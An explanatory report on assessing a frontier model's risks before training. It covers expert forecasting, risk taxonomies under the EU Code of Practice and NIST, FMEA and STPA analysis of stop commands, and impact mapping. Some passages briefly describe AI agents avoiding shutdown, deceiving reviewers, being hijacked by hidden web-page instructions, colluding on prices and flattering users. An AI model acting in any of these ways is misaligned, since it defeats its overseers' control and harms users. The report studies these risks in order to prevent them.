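| AI Digest: best Cybench score in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest: best FrontierMath score in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
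| AI Digest: OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to "high" in 2025 | 30% chance | Happened |
| LEAP experts: longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The AI Digest's respondents did well on several benchmarks, perhaps because most of them already expected very fast progress. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-Bench Verified was slightly too high, as was the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues. They did badly on two of the subjects that matter most to a risk assessment. Their worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, and they were also too low on biological risk.

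Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75%. Corrections to forecasts can also overshoot. When her January forecast began to look too low, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she now guessed a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. By late November, models had reached a time horizon of one work week, well below her revised guess.

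A developer therefore shouldn't simply move every expert's date three years earlier, but it has good reason not to delay a safeguard just because a panel says the danger is five years away.

In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. The comparison somewhat favored the algorithm, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the developer should start from a trend wherever it has one and ask experts what might disrupt it.

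### Combining forecasts that disagree

A developer that consults only one expert will probably end up with a forecast range that is too narrow, because experts disagree a great deal about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If those halves are variances, the full spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range.

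Suppose five experts put the chance that the example model could carry out the whole ransomware attack at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 19%, the median is 10%, and averaging the log-odds gives 12%. If the developer's plan calls for stronger security above 15%, only the mean would require it. Because the formula can change the decision, the developer should choose it before the experts answer. The median is a reasonable default, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But the developer should also find out why one expert said 60%, in case that person knows something the others don't.

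Averaging experts' ranges can produce a forecast that all of them consider unlikely. If one expert expects a time horizon of 10 to 20 hours and another expects 60 to 100, averaging the ends gives 35 to 60 hours, which is outside both ranges. It's better to average their whole probability distributions with equal weight, because the combined forecast then has two peaks that show the disagreement.

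Choosing the right forecasters may matter more than the formula for combining their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the top ten bots scored almost the same as the professionals, at −0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. However, a developer would have to pick its top ten from earlier results, before knowing which forecasters would do best on the new questions.

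It is hard to know in advance which kind of expert to trust. Superforecasters beat virologists on the laboratory trial, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which they underestimated AI benchmark results more than other groups did. The paper recommends scoring people on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which suits a developer planning its next model. But a good score on those milestones doesn't show that the same person's estimate of catastrophic risk is reliable. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

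Discussion can help, but it should come after forecasters have written down their own forecasts and reasons. In the follow-up to the laboratory trial, forecasters' ranges narrowed after they saw the results and each other's answers. Because they saw both at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from following the group.

### Independence from the developer

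Ten employees who have read the same internal memo tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of their forecasts is no more accurate than the average of two independent forecasts. Adding a few outsiders would improve the average more than adding ten more employees.

Employees also have an interest in a low risk estimate. Barnett and Thiergart warn that when a test gives an alarming result, economic and political pressure will push people to look for a quick fix or argue that the science is too immature to justify stopping. A forecast is even easier to argue away than a test result. Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving outside auditors the same access to models as the developer's own staff. NIST suggests that developers choose their red teams (people who try to get around a model's safeguards) partly for independence and a lack of conflicting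 incentives. It would be sensible to require both this access and this independence for forecasters.

Outside forecasters know less about the planned model than employees do, so the developer should give them a confidential briefing on its data, compute and training methods. Employees should make forecasts too, and the developer should record the two groups' forecasts separately. A large gap between them is worth investigating before training starts.

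The developer should also let an outsider judge whether each forecast came true. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion in 2025, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April, so nobody could settle the question. A forecast that names a specific test and score avoids this problem.

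## How is a risk taxonomy built for one model?

A model-specific risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the risks one particular model could create, based on its planned design, data, abilities and uses. The developer builds it after forecasting what the model will be able to do. A general catalogue might include the risk that AI could help with cyberattacks, while the example model's taxonomy would include the risk that a criminal gang could use its extra coding skill, and its ability to work for days, to break into a hospital's network from start to finish. The more specific entry gives the developer a defined risk to forecast, test for and prevent.

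### General catalogues

Catalogues are still a good place to start, because they cover risks that a team might miss outside its own specialism. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published lists. Its first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 sources (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, counts 1,725 from 74 sources. Many of the sources describe the same dangers in different words, so the number of separate risks is much smaller.

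The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a repository that sorts risks by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Stealing a model's weights before release counts as human, intentional and pre-deployment. An agent deleting the wrong records for a customer counts as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

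By subject, the repository has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The first six domains are close to the categories that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind used in 2022, in an early taxonomy of 21 risks from language models. It covered both observed and expected risks. The biggest addition since then is the seventh domain, which includes AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities. Those are now among the main worries in a frontier assessment, so a developer relying on the 2022 list would have needed to add them.

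NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) is much shorter, with 12 risks listed in alphabetical order, from information about chemical and biological weapons to problems with components that other companies supply. They include "confabulation", which means confidently stating something false, and harm from how people and AI systems work together. A developer can check a plan against the 12 risks in an afternoon, but NIST wrote the list for generative AI in general, and it doesn't show which risks a particular model makes worse.

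### The EU Code's procedure

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out an official procedure for turning a broad catalogue of risks into a list for one model. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter currently applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the example model will use a hundred times that amount.

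The procedure is in Commitment 2, and the lists it relies on are in Appendix 1. A developer needs to do five things:

1. Compile a list of candidate risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature of each risk and where it comes from.
3. Select the risks that are systemic.
4. Add four specified risks, whatever the analysis found.
5. Write scenarios showing how each risk on the final list could lead to harm.

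The Code's examples for the first step include major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, harm to animals and concentration of power. The developer must also consider similar models, past incidents and information from regulators.

The Code treats a risk as systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread that impact at scale through the companies and people who use the model. Six other features add to the concern, including harm that happens too fast for safeguards, harm that is hard to reverse, and harm that a few people can inflict on many.

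Appendix 1 then lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. An affordance is something the model's setup allows it to do, such as use tools or act without approval. For the example model, the relevant capabilities include planning over long periods, using tools and finding ways into computer systems. The propensities include unreliability and resistance to having its goals changed. The other sources include weak human oversight, the number of users and the chance that someone steals the weights.

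Affordances deserve as much attention as capabilities. If two developers have identical models, but only one lets its model run commands without approval, that developer's model can cause harm in more ways. Yet Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and cover less systematically what the model can access and how people will use it.

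These are the four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone carry out an attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

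The Code requires the full procedure at least before a model goes on the market, but a developer can do most of Commitment 2 when it has only a plan for the model. The developer should also keep some risks that the Code's tests would exclude. For example, an agent that wipes one customer's database probably isn't a systemic risk, because weaker models can do that too and the damage may be limited to one company, but the customer would still expect the developer to have considered it.

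### From the plan to the list

The Code leaves developers to work out how a particular design choice leads to a particular risk. A practical method has six steps.

1. **List the design choices.** Write down the planned compute, data, tools, degree of autonomy, users and form of release, and mark everything that differs from the previous model.
2. **Derive abilities, tendencies and access.** For each choice, ask what the model could newly do, how it might tend to behave and what it could reach. Use the upper end of the forecast range.
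3. **Attach a pathway to harm.** Say who does what with the model, what happens next and who gets hurt. If nobody can think of a pathway, keep the item on a separate list for later.
4. **Merge duplicates.** Combine two entries if the same chain of events leads to both and the same safeguards would stop them.
5. **Rank the entries.** Sort by severity first, then by likelihood, and give extra attention to risks the previous model did not have.
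6. **Record what you left out.** Give a reason for each exclusion and say what would make you reconsider it.

Letting the example model work for days leads to three different risks, so "works for days" can't be a single entry. The model gains the ability to finish long projects, including long cyberattacks. It may also have a tendency to keep following a badly worded instruction long after a person would have stopped to ask. Finally, it has access to any passwords that a customer leaves with it over a weekend.

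Deciding which risks to merge takes some judgement. Ransomware attacks on a hospital and on a water company can share an entry because the gang would use the same skills for both, and the developer would use much the same safeguards. The entry can also include the separate threat profile for government spying.

An exclusion might read "We left out control of factory machinery because we will not connect the model to any. We will reconsider if a customer asks to connect it." Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the list, known to risk managers as a risk register, also include its scope and assumptions, how the team found each risk, and what has changed between versions. A new employee could then tell whether the team considered and excluded a risk or never thought of it.

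### Failure mode analysis

Engineers have techniques for finding risks that a group might miss when brainstorming. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) reports that engineers have used it since the 1940s, including on military technology and the Apollo missions. They list what each part of a system is supposed to do, work out how each function could go wrong, and identify the causes and effects (*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 2025).

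*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds the signals that would reveal each failure and the controls that could prevent or limit it. It applies the method to people and organisations as well as data, models and tools. For example, a monitor may detect a problem but fail to prevent harm because nobody knows whom to call.

The example model's developer could apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the filter that removes hazardous papers from the extra biology data. In the table, the developer scores each failure's severity and likelihood from 1 to 10 and multiplies the two scores.

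| Failure | Cause | Effect | How to notice it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses hazardous papers | It can't read scanned pages | The model learns dangerous methods | Check a random sample by hand | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| The filter removes harmless papers | It rejects anything with the word "virus" | The model is worse at medicine | Compare medical scores in small training runs | 3 × 8 = 24 |

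The analysis found that the filter can't read scans, which is a specific, fixable fault. But the scores rank the nuisance above the possible catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a similar AI example, in which a model learns to deceive the people who review its answers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the likelihood as low but not zero, and concludes that the combined score is extreme. Simply multiplying the two ratings on a ten-point scale wouldn't give that result, which is a good reason to rank by severity first.

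FMEA works best on parts that a team can examine separately. It is less useful when every part works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with those combinations. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's theory that safety depends on how people, machines and their surroundings interact. An analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are instructions or interventions that could lead to harm in particular circumstances. There are four steps:

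1. Define the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. For a company repairing a roof, as Rismani and colleagues explain, the loss might be a worker's death and the hazard a bare edge. The company can put a fence on that roof but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof is outside the boundary.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
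3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, comes in the wrong circumstances, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why that might happen, and add requirements to prevent it.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests using STPA before pre-training to check whether a developer could keep an unusually capable model under control. The system would include the model, the computers and the staff. Engineers and automated tools would be the controllers, and tests during training would supply information about the model.

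For the example model, one control action is an engineer's command to stop an agent that is working for a customer.

| Problem with the stop command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer thinks the alert is another false alarm |
| It comes in the wrong circumstances | The agent is halfway through moving a database, and stopping leaves the records unusable |
| It comes too late | The alert waits in a queue while the agent deletes files |
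| It ends too soon | The pause expires after an hour and the agent carries on |

If the alert takes 30 minutes to reach the engineer and the agent runs 20 commands a minute, the agent will run 600 commands before anyone can stop it. The alert system and the engineer may both work as planned, so looking for a broken part wouldn't reveal the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same general point about AI systems. The developer could respond by making the agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible.

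Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical frontier company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that a stop command could come too late, either because the company took too long to approve it or because the warning was delayed. They also used a related method, which examines everyday variation in how people and systems work, and identified a danger in switching models. The new model can behave differently from the old one on its first day, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. That would apply to the example model as soon as staff start using it.

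STPA takes a lot of time and has no standard procedure. Koessler and Schuett note that experts disagree about whether it finds more causes than older techniques or just different ones. They suggest starting with a bow tie, a simpler diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safeguards in between. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might get different results. They had no operating data, so they did not rank the hazards. A developer could use FMEA for separate components, such as the data filter, and save STPA for the arrangements to monitor and stop the model.

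### The example model's taxonomy

Suppose the predecessor did only short tasks and a person approved each risky action. A first version of the example model's taxonomy might look like this, with the worst plausible outcomes near the top. The percentages are the forecasts from earlier sections.

| Risk | Planned choices behind it | Pathway to harm | Compared with the predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
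| Help with biological weapons | Extra biology data, more compute | A small group gets past laboratory problems that had defeated it | Larger: the troubleshooting score rises from 30% to 62% |
| Loss of control | Days of unattended work, staff use before release | The model pursues an unintended goal on the company's computers and avoids shutdown | Mostly new: a person used to approve risky actions |
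| Theft of the weights | A more capable model with closed weights | A thief runs the model without its safeguards | Larger: the weights are worth more to a thief |
| Cyberattacks | Extra code data, days of unattended work | A gang breaks into a hospital's network and demands a ransom | Larger: the break-in rate rises from 12% to 26% |
| Harmful manipulation | More compute, days of unattended work | A campaigner has the model befriend thousands of voters under false names | Larger: a person used to have to manage the conversations |
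| Hijacking | Tools and unattended work | Hidden instructions on a web page make the agent send a customer's files to a stranger | Mostly new: the person approving the action could have refused |
| Unnoticed mistakes | Days of unattended work | The agent deletes records on Saturday and nobody finds out until Monday | New |
| Fewer first jobs for programmers | Extra code data, days of unattended work | Employers give the model the work that beginners used to do | Larger: the model can do whole projects |

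The last row is hard to rank, because lost opportunities for thousands of people don't fit on a scale designed for attacks and accidents.

All three of the new or mostly new risks come from letting the model work unattended. A team that looked only for higher test scores could have missed them all. The developer can reduce these risks relatively easily by keeping human approval for irreversible actions, at least until it has more experience with the model. That wouldn't do much about biological weapons, where a user may need only written advice.

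The comparison also shows whether the developer can reuse the predecessor's assessment. The Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk if it foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on relevant tests (apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk), and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The example model would probably not qualify on any row that the Code covers. Its test scores for manipulation might barely change, but weeks of unattended conversation are a new scenario.

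### Overlapping categories

Koessler and Schuett explain that people who design taxonomies usually want every risk to fit in exactly one category. This rarely works for AI. In the MIT repository, a ransomware attack on a hospital could go under cyberattacks by malicious actors or under AI with dangerous capabilities. If the attackers had first stolen the model's weights, it could also go under security. The Code says its own types of risk overlap in some cases.

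Overlapping categories help a team find risks, because somebody who misses one under "security" may find it under "malicious actors". But they can also lead the team to count the same harm more than once. If the example model would lead to two extra hospital attacks a year, and the attacks appear under three headings, a careless total would be six. The developer can avoid this by giving each pathway one main entry and putting cross-references under the other headings. A good main entry is the event the developer has the best chance of preventing, such as the theft of model weights that are later used in a biological attack.

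### Looking for risks nobody has listed

A taxonomy can look complete just because every category has an entry. Koessler and Schuett warn that taxonomies will almost always miss some risks. They therefore recommend keeping at least two complementary taxonomies for catastrophic risks and reviewing them regularly, for example every three or six months.

A team can quickly check for missing risks by combining categories and looking for combinations with no entries. The MIT repository's three causal questions each have two answers besides "other", which makes eight combinations. The example model's table has no risk that is human-caused, unintentional and pre-deployment. A team that noticed this gap might think of an engineer who accidentally leaves a working password in a test environment, where the agent finds it.

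A team can also start from a harm and work backwards. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method, in which a team repeatedly asks how an event could come about and draws the causes as the bones of a fish. In their example, an agent avoids being shut down, and asking how leads the team to moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift between researchers. Ziosi and colleagues also describe techniques that use prompts such as "no", "more" and "less". The example model's developer might use "more" to ask what happens if customers leave an agent running for two months instead of two days.

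Past incidents are another source of risk categories. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* drew its categories from 499 publicly reported incidents. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted publicity over those that were most likely or most harmful. Incident databases also can't include accidents that only a more capable model could cause.

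Those require experiments. The Code requires open-ended testing, and NIST suggests similar experiments on checkpoints. Before training, the developer can test the new model's predecessor this way, giving it the new model's tools and letting it run for days in a sealed environment.

The developer can estimate how many risks it has missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams work separately. The first lists 30 risks, the second lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 60% of the first team's risks. If it also found about 60% of all the risks, its 24 imply a total of about 40. Together the teams have listed 36, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the well-known risks and miss the obscure ones. Still, if the two lists hardly overlap, neither is close to complete.

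Some risks will remain unknown whatever the developer does, which is another reason for general precautions such as containment and a tested way to stop the model.

### Do fixed lists favour famous dangers?

Critics often complain that lists like the Code's four specified risks steer attention to a few well-known dangers. Companies must assess those four every time but decide for themselves whether any other risk is systemic. The four are also suited to capability tests, and the Code requires companies to set measurable risk levels for them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which a model's test performance may not reveal. A team with limited time will naturally spend it on the risks it must report and knows how to measure.

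However, companies were leaving out well-known risks before the Code existed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) found that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks on the Code's list. Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all, and Meta's left out loss of control. A fixed list would widen these companies' assessments.

The complaint therefore supports adding to the list more than abolishing it. The developer of the example model could treat the four on the list as a minimum, then write at least one sentence on why each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains does or doesn't matter for this model. It could also reserve some of the team's time for risks outside the four, so that the required work doesn't take all of it.

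Even a well-known risk needs scenarios listed under it, including some that begin before the model is released. A company that listed "loss of control" but only considered scenarios beginning after release could have been unprepared for something like the breach by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

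## How are effects on individuals, groups, organisations and society mapped?

An impact map shows who a planned model could help or harm. For each entry in its risk taxonomy, the developer works out how the risk would affect individuals, groups such as a profession or a language community, organisations, and society. Before training, the developer can map only effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase from negligence and product safety law that the EU's AI Act also uses. Three voluntary procedures describe how to do the mapping, but people disagree about how much of it is the developer's responsibility.

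### One harm at four levels

The example model's taxonomy includes harmful manipulation. Suppose a campaigner in a city of 200,000 voters has the model pose as a friendly neighbour and chat with 20,000 of them for weeks. Just before the election, the model sends them a false message that their polling station has moved, and 800 of them believe it and miss the vote.

Each of those people loses a vote and perhaps what seemed to be a friend. The campaigner had concentrated on one language community because few journalists could read the messages. Six hundred of the 800 people belong to that community, which has 3,000 voters, so it has lost a fifth of its votes. Turnout for the whole city falls by just 0.4 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

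The firm that printed the polling cards gets the blame for the confusion, loses its contract and has to pay lawyers to clear its name. Then the story comes out, and the winner's margin turns out to have been 500 votes. People who never used the model now have reason to doubt the result, and some will doubt the next election too.

An assessor who stopped at individuals would have recorded 800 lost votes and missed most of the damage.

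### Harms that show up at only one level

Some harms are small for each person but large in total. If the example model misreads rental agreements and costs one tenant in fifty $30, hardly anyone will complain, but if ten million tenants use it, the total is $6 million. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that risks to individuals can become severe or even catastrophic by accumulating, or because the same thing goes wrong for many people at once.

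Hiring is an example of the same failure affecting many people. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If ten employers use ten different tools whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all of them reject a particular good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer sees a 20% error rate either way, so none of them can tell from it that all ten have rejected her.

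Averages can also hide harm to a group. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time for most users, but only 60% of the time for one user in twenty, is still right about 95% of the time overall. Rare but severe harms can be obvious to the people affected and still not show up in national statistics. For example, a family would know if a model's advice led to a relative's death, but one death would not noticeably change the national figures.

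The energy used in training mainly burdens society, and does so even if nobody ever uses the model. It is one of the few effects the developer can calculate before training. If the developer's computers perform 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, counting the energy used for cooling, the example model's run will use about 560 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 50,000 American homes use in a year.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

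In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Britain's House of Lords ruled that manufacturers owe a duty of care to people they can reasonably foresee injuring, even if those people bought nothing from them. The woman who sued had fallen ill after finding the remains of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her.

Foreseeability also limits what a careless person has to pay for. In 1951 oil leaked from a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, into Sydney Harbour and later caught fire at a wharf. The Privy Council, a court of final appeal for Australia at the time, ruled in 1961 that the people responsible for the leak were liable only for the kinds of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen. In 1966, with different evidence about the same fire, it ruled that the ship's engineer should have foreseen a small risk of fire and should have acted on it because stopping the leak would have been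 easy. A developer can apply the same reasoning to an unlikely harm that is easy to prevent.

Product safety law also requires manufacturers to plan for how people really behave, such as using a screwdriver to open a paint tin. The standards bodies ISO and IEC apply this idea to AI in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", and notes that users include children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The definition doesn't cover the voters in the manipulation example, who never chose to use the model, so the developer has to identify them by listing everyone the model could affect. The developer also needs separate threat profiles for deliberate attackers.

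The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights and society, so a developer has to assess foreseeable harms before they happen. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognise that they should consider any reasonably foreseeable software that others may build around the model and computing power available to run it. The example model's developer should therefore take into account the tools the model could foreseeably be given.

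The Act's definition doesn't explain how to apply the phrase to a model that nobody has trained yet. A practical approach is to call a harm reasonably foreseeable if it meets any of three tests:

- It has already happened with a similar model. Earlier agents have deleted files that their users wanted to keep.
- It follows from the intended design. If the example model works all weekend without supervision, some of its mistakes will go unnoticed until Monday.
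- Competent outsiders predict it. A labour economist might expect firms to hire fewer junior programmers.

Outsiders have predicted so many different effects of AI that the developer needs to filter their predictions. It should look for a relevant expert who can explain how the model could cause the harm, and preferably for two who reached the same view independently.

### A borderline case: shop prices

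Suppose thousands of small shops tell the example model to manage their prices for a month and maximise profit. In some towns, most shops use it. The agents learn that competitors soon match any price cut, so they stop cutting prices. Prices rise by 8%, even though no shopkeeper asked for collusion and the agents never discussed prices with each other.

There are good reasons to call this foreseeable. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents built on large language models kept prices above the competitive level in a simulated market without being told to collude. The developer also designed the model to work for a month without supervision. The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

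On the other side, the developer is selling an agent for code and biology. The predecessor could only do short tasks, so it provides no evidence about how a model would set prices over a month. The effect depends on how many shops in the same town choose the same model, which nobody can know before training. A simulated market is also much simpler than a real town, where customers can drive to the next town. If this effect counts as foreseeable, a developer might have to study every trade in the economy.

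The harm probably belongs on the map, because the developer needs to foresee only the kind of harm (agents keeping prices high without being told to), not the towns or the 8%. But the evidence about real markets is weak, so for now it justifies only a response that takes little effort, such as running the previous model in a simulated market and watching for customers who use the new model to set prices.

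### Was dependence on chatbots foreseeable?

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a real case for the three tests. Some users became emotionally dependent on it, and some versions flattered users or agreed with dangerous ideas.

Dependence would have passed all three tests before GPT-4o's release. People had confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s, and in 2023 users of the companion app Replika were distraught when the company changed their companions' behaviour. GPT-4o's design included real-time speech with an expressive voice. Laura Weidinger and colleagues had warned in their early taxonomy that people might treat conversational models as human and rely on them too much.

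OpenAI listed emotional reliance as a risk in the safety document it published for GPT-4o in August 2024, after early testers had used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model. But in April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company admitted that its checks before deployment had no specific test for this behaviour. It also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

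The number of people affected was harder to predict. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people a week, so even a small change in how the model responds could affect a very large number of vulnerable people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused these users' distress, and many would have been in distress without it.

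OpenAI had listed emotional reliance as a risk but had not added a test for flattery to the checks before each update, and this omission seems to have been the main failure. The developer of the example model should attach a test to each serious entry on its map. It should also review the map before post-training, because the flattery came from that stage.

### Three procedures for mapping effects

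NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Most organisations would set up their policies under Govern and then move to Map. In Map, they record the system's purposes, likely users, expected settings and relevant laws, along with its possible effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. They then estimate the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. They also record how much risk they will tolerate.

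This is awkward for a frontier model, which people can use for almost anything. Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore adapted NIST's framework for general-purpose models. In version 1.1 of their profile, from January 2025, they tell developers to look beyond the intended uses. They also turn articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, such as how a system could lead to a loss of privacy or displace workers. A developer then checks for factors that could make harm severe, including the same bias or failure across many uses, damage to democratic processes, and harmful manipulation.

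The Berkeley profile also applies to models that only a developer's own staff will use, so it suits the example model's first months. But version 1.1 left problems specific to agents for future work. In February 2026 the same centre published a separate 67-page profile for agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The example model's developer would need both profiles.

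ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025. The standard provides guidance and doesn't require certification, according to the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. It includes a template for recording intended and unintended uses, data, affected people, benefits and harms. The final draft defines an impact assessment in terms of individuals, groups and societies, without mentioning organisations. Companies can cover their own losses in business and financial assessments, which the standard encourages them to coordinate with the impact assessment. However, both kinds of assessment could easily leave out the printing firm in the manipulation example.

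The procedures differ somewhat on timing and consultation.

| Procedure | When to do it | Whom to consult |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Map function | Before an initial decision to design, develop or deploy a system, and again as circumstances change | A diverse internal team; outside collaborators, users and affected communities, depending on the risk |
| The Berkeley profile | When deciding whether to go ahead with each major stage or investment | People from several disciplines; communities that may use the system or feel its effects, throughout its life |
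| ISO/IEC 42005 | At design, at deployment and when significant changes occur | Users, vulnerable groups and others affected; legal, technical, ethical and business experts |

All three allow for an assessment before training. A frontier training run is a major investment. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard also lists changes in a system's data, complexity, performance or intended use as reasons to reassess it, and recommends doing so before making the change. The example model differs from its predecessor in all four ways, so its developer should finish the new assessment before the run begins.

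Consultation is harder at this stage because nobody can try the model. The developer could give the predecessor the new tools and let junior programmers, for instance, watch it attempt their work. The developer could then ask the programmers what would worry them if the agent were more reliable and could work for days. ISO/IEC also mentions labour representatives as possible contributors. The developer can describe what it expects the model to do without revealing the training method.

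### A map for the example model

The developer could start with a small grid like this one, which includes a benefit because all three procedures cover benefits as well as harms.

| Effect, and why it is foreseeable | Individuals | Groups | Organisations | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed mistakes (follows from unattended work) | A patient's appointment disappears | The agent loses more records of people with names it often misreads | A clinic has to rebuild its database | Many clinics fail in the same way in the same week |
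| Fewer first jobs for programmers (outsiders predict it) | A graduate can't find work | People who can't afford unpaid internships fall behind | Firms save money now but lack experienced staff later | Fewer people can check code written by AI |
| Emotional dependence (known from chatbots) | A user stops seeing friends | Teenagers and isolated people are at greater risk | A firm finds that staff confide in its coding agent | Not known yet |
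| Monitoring for misuse (follows from planned safeguards) | An employee reads a stranger's private conversation | People avoid asking about their health or religion | The developer's staff see a client's trade secrets | People come to expect surveillance |
| Faster medical research (benefit; follows from the extra biology data) | A patient gets an earlier diagnosis | People with rare diseases gain most | Small laboratories can run larger studies | Countries are better prepared for epidemics |

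Safeguards can also do harm, as the row on monitoring shows. In its comments on NIST's misuse guidelines, CDT warned that users may type very sensitive information, and that preventing misuse doesn't justify reading their conversations indiscriminately. It recommends techniques that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated prompts. These may miss a single dangerous user, so the developer has to weigh that loss against the gain in privacy.

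Next, the developer estimates the likelihood and size of the effects. Suppose 200,000 people a year take their first programming job in the countries where the developer sells the model, and the developer expects that number to fall by 2% to 10%. Between 4,000 and 20,000 people a year would then have to find another way into the industry. If none of them did, the industry would have 20,000 to 100,000 fewer programmers after five years. This range is wide, but it is more useful to a government planning training courses than the phrase "possible effects on employment".

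### Who should assess what?

Many civil society groups and researchers want developers to take discrimination, privacy, jobs and emotional dependence as seriously as catastrophe. The Berkeley team's *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls for mandatory standards that cover rights as well as safety, and for regulators with the power to enforce them. Barrett and colleagues also argue that rights and safety are connected, because harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe and catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most.

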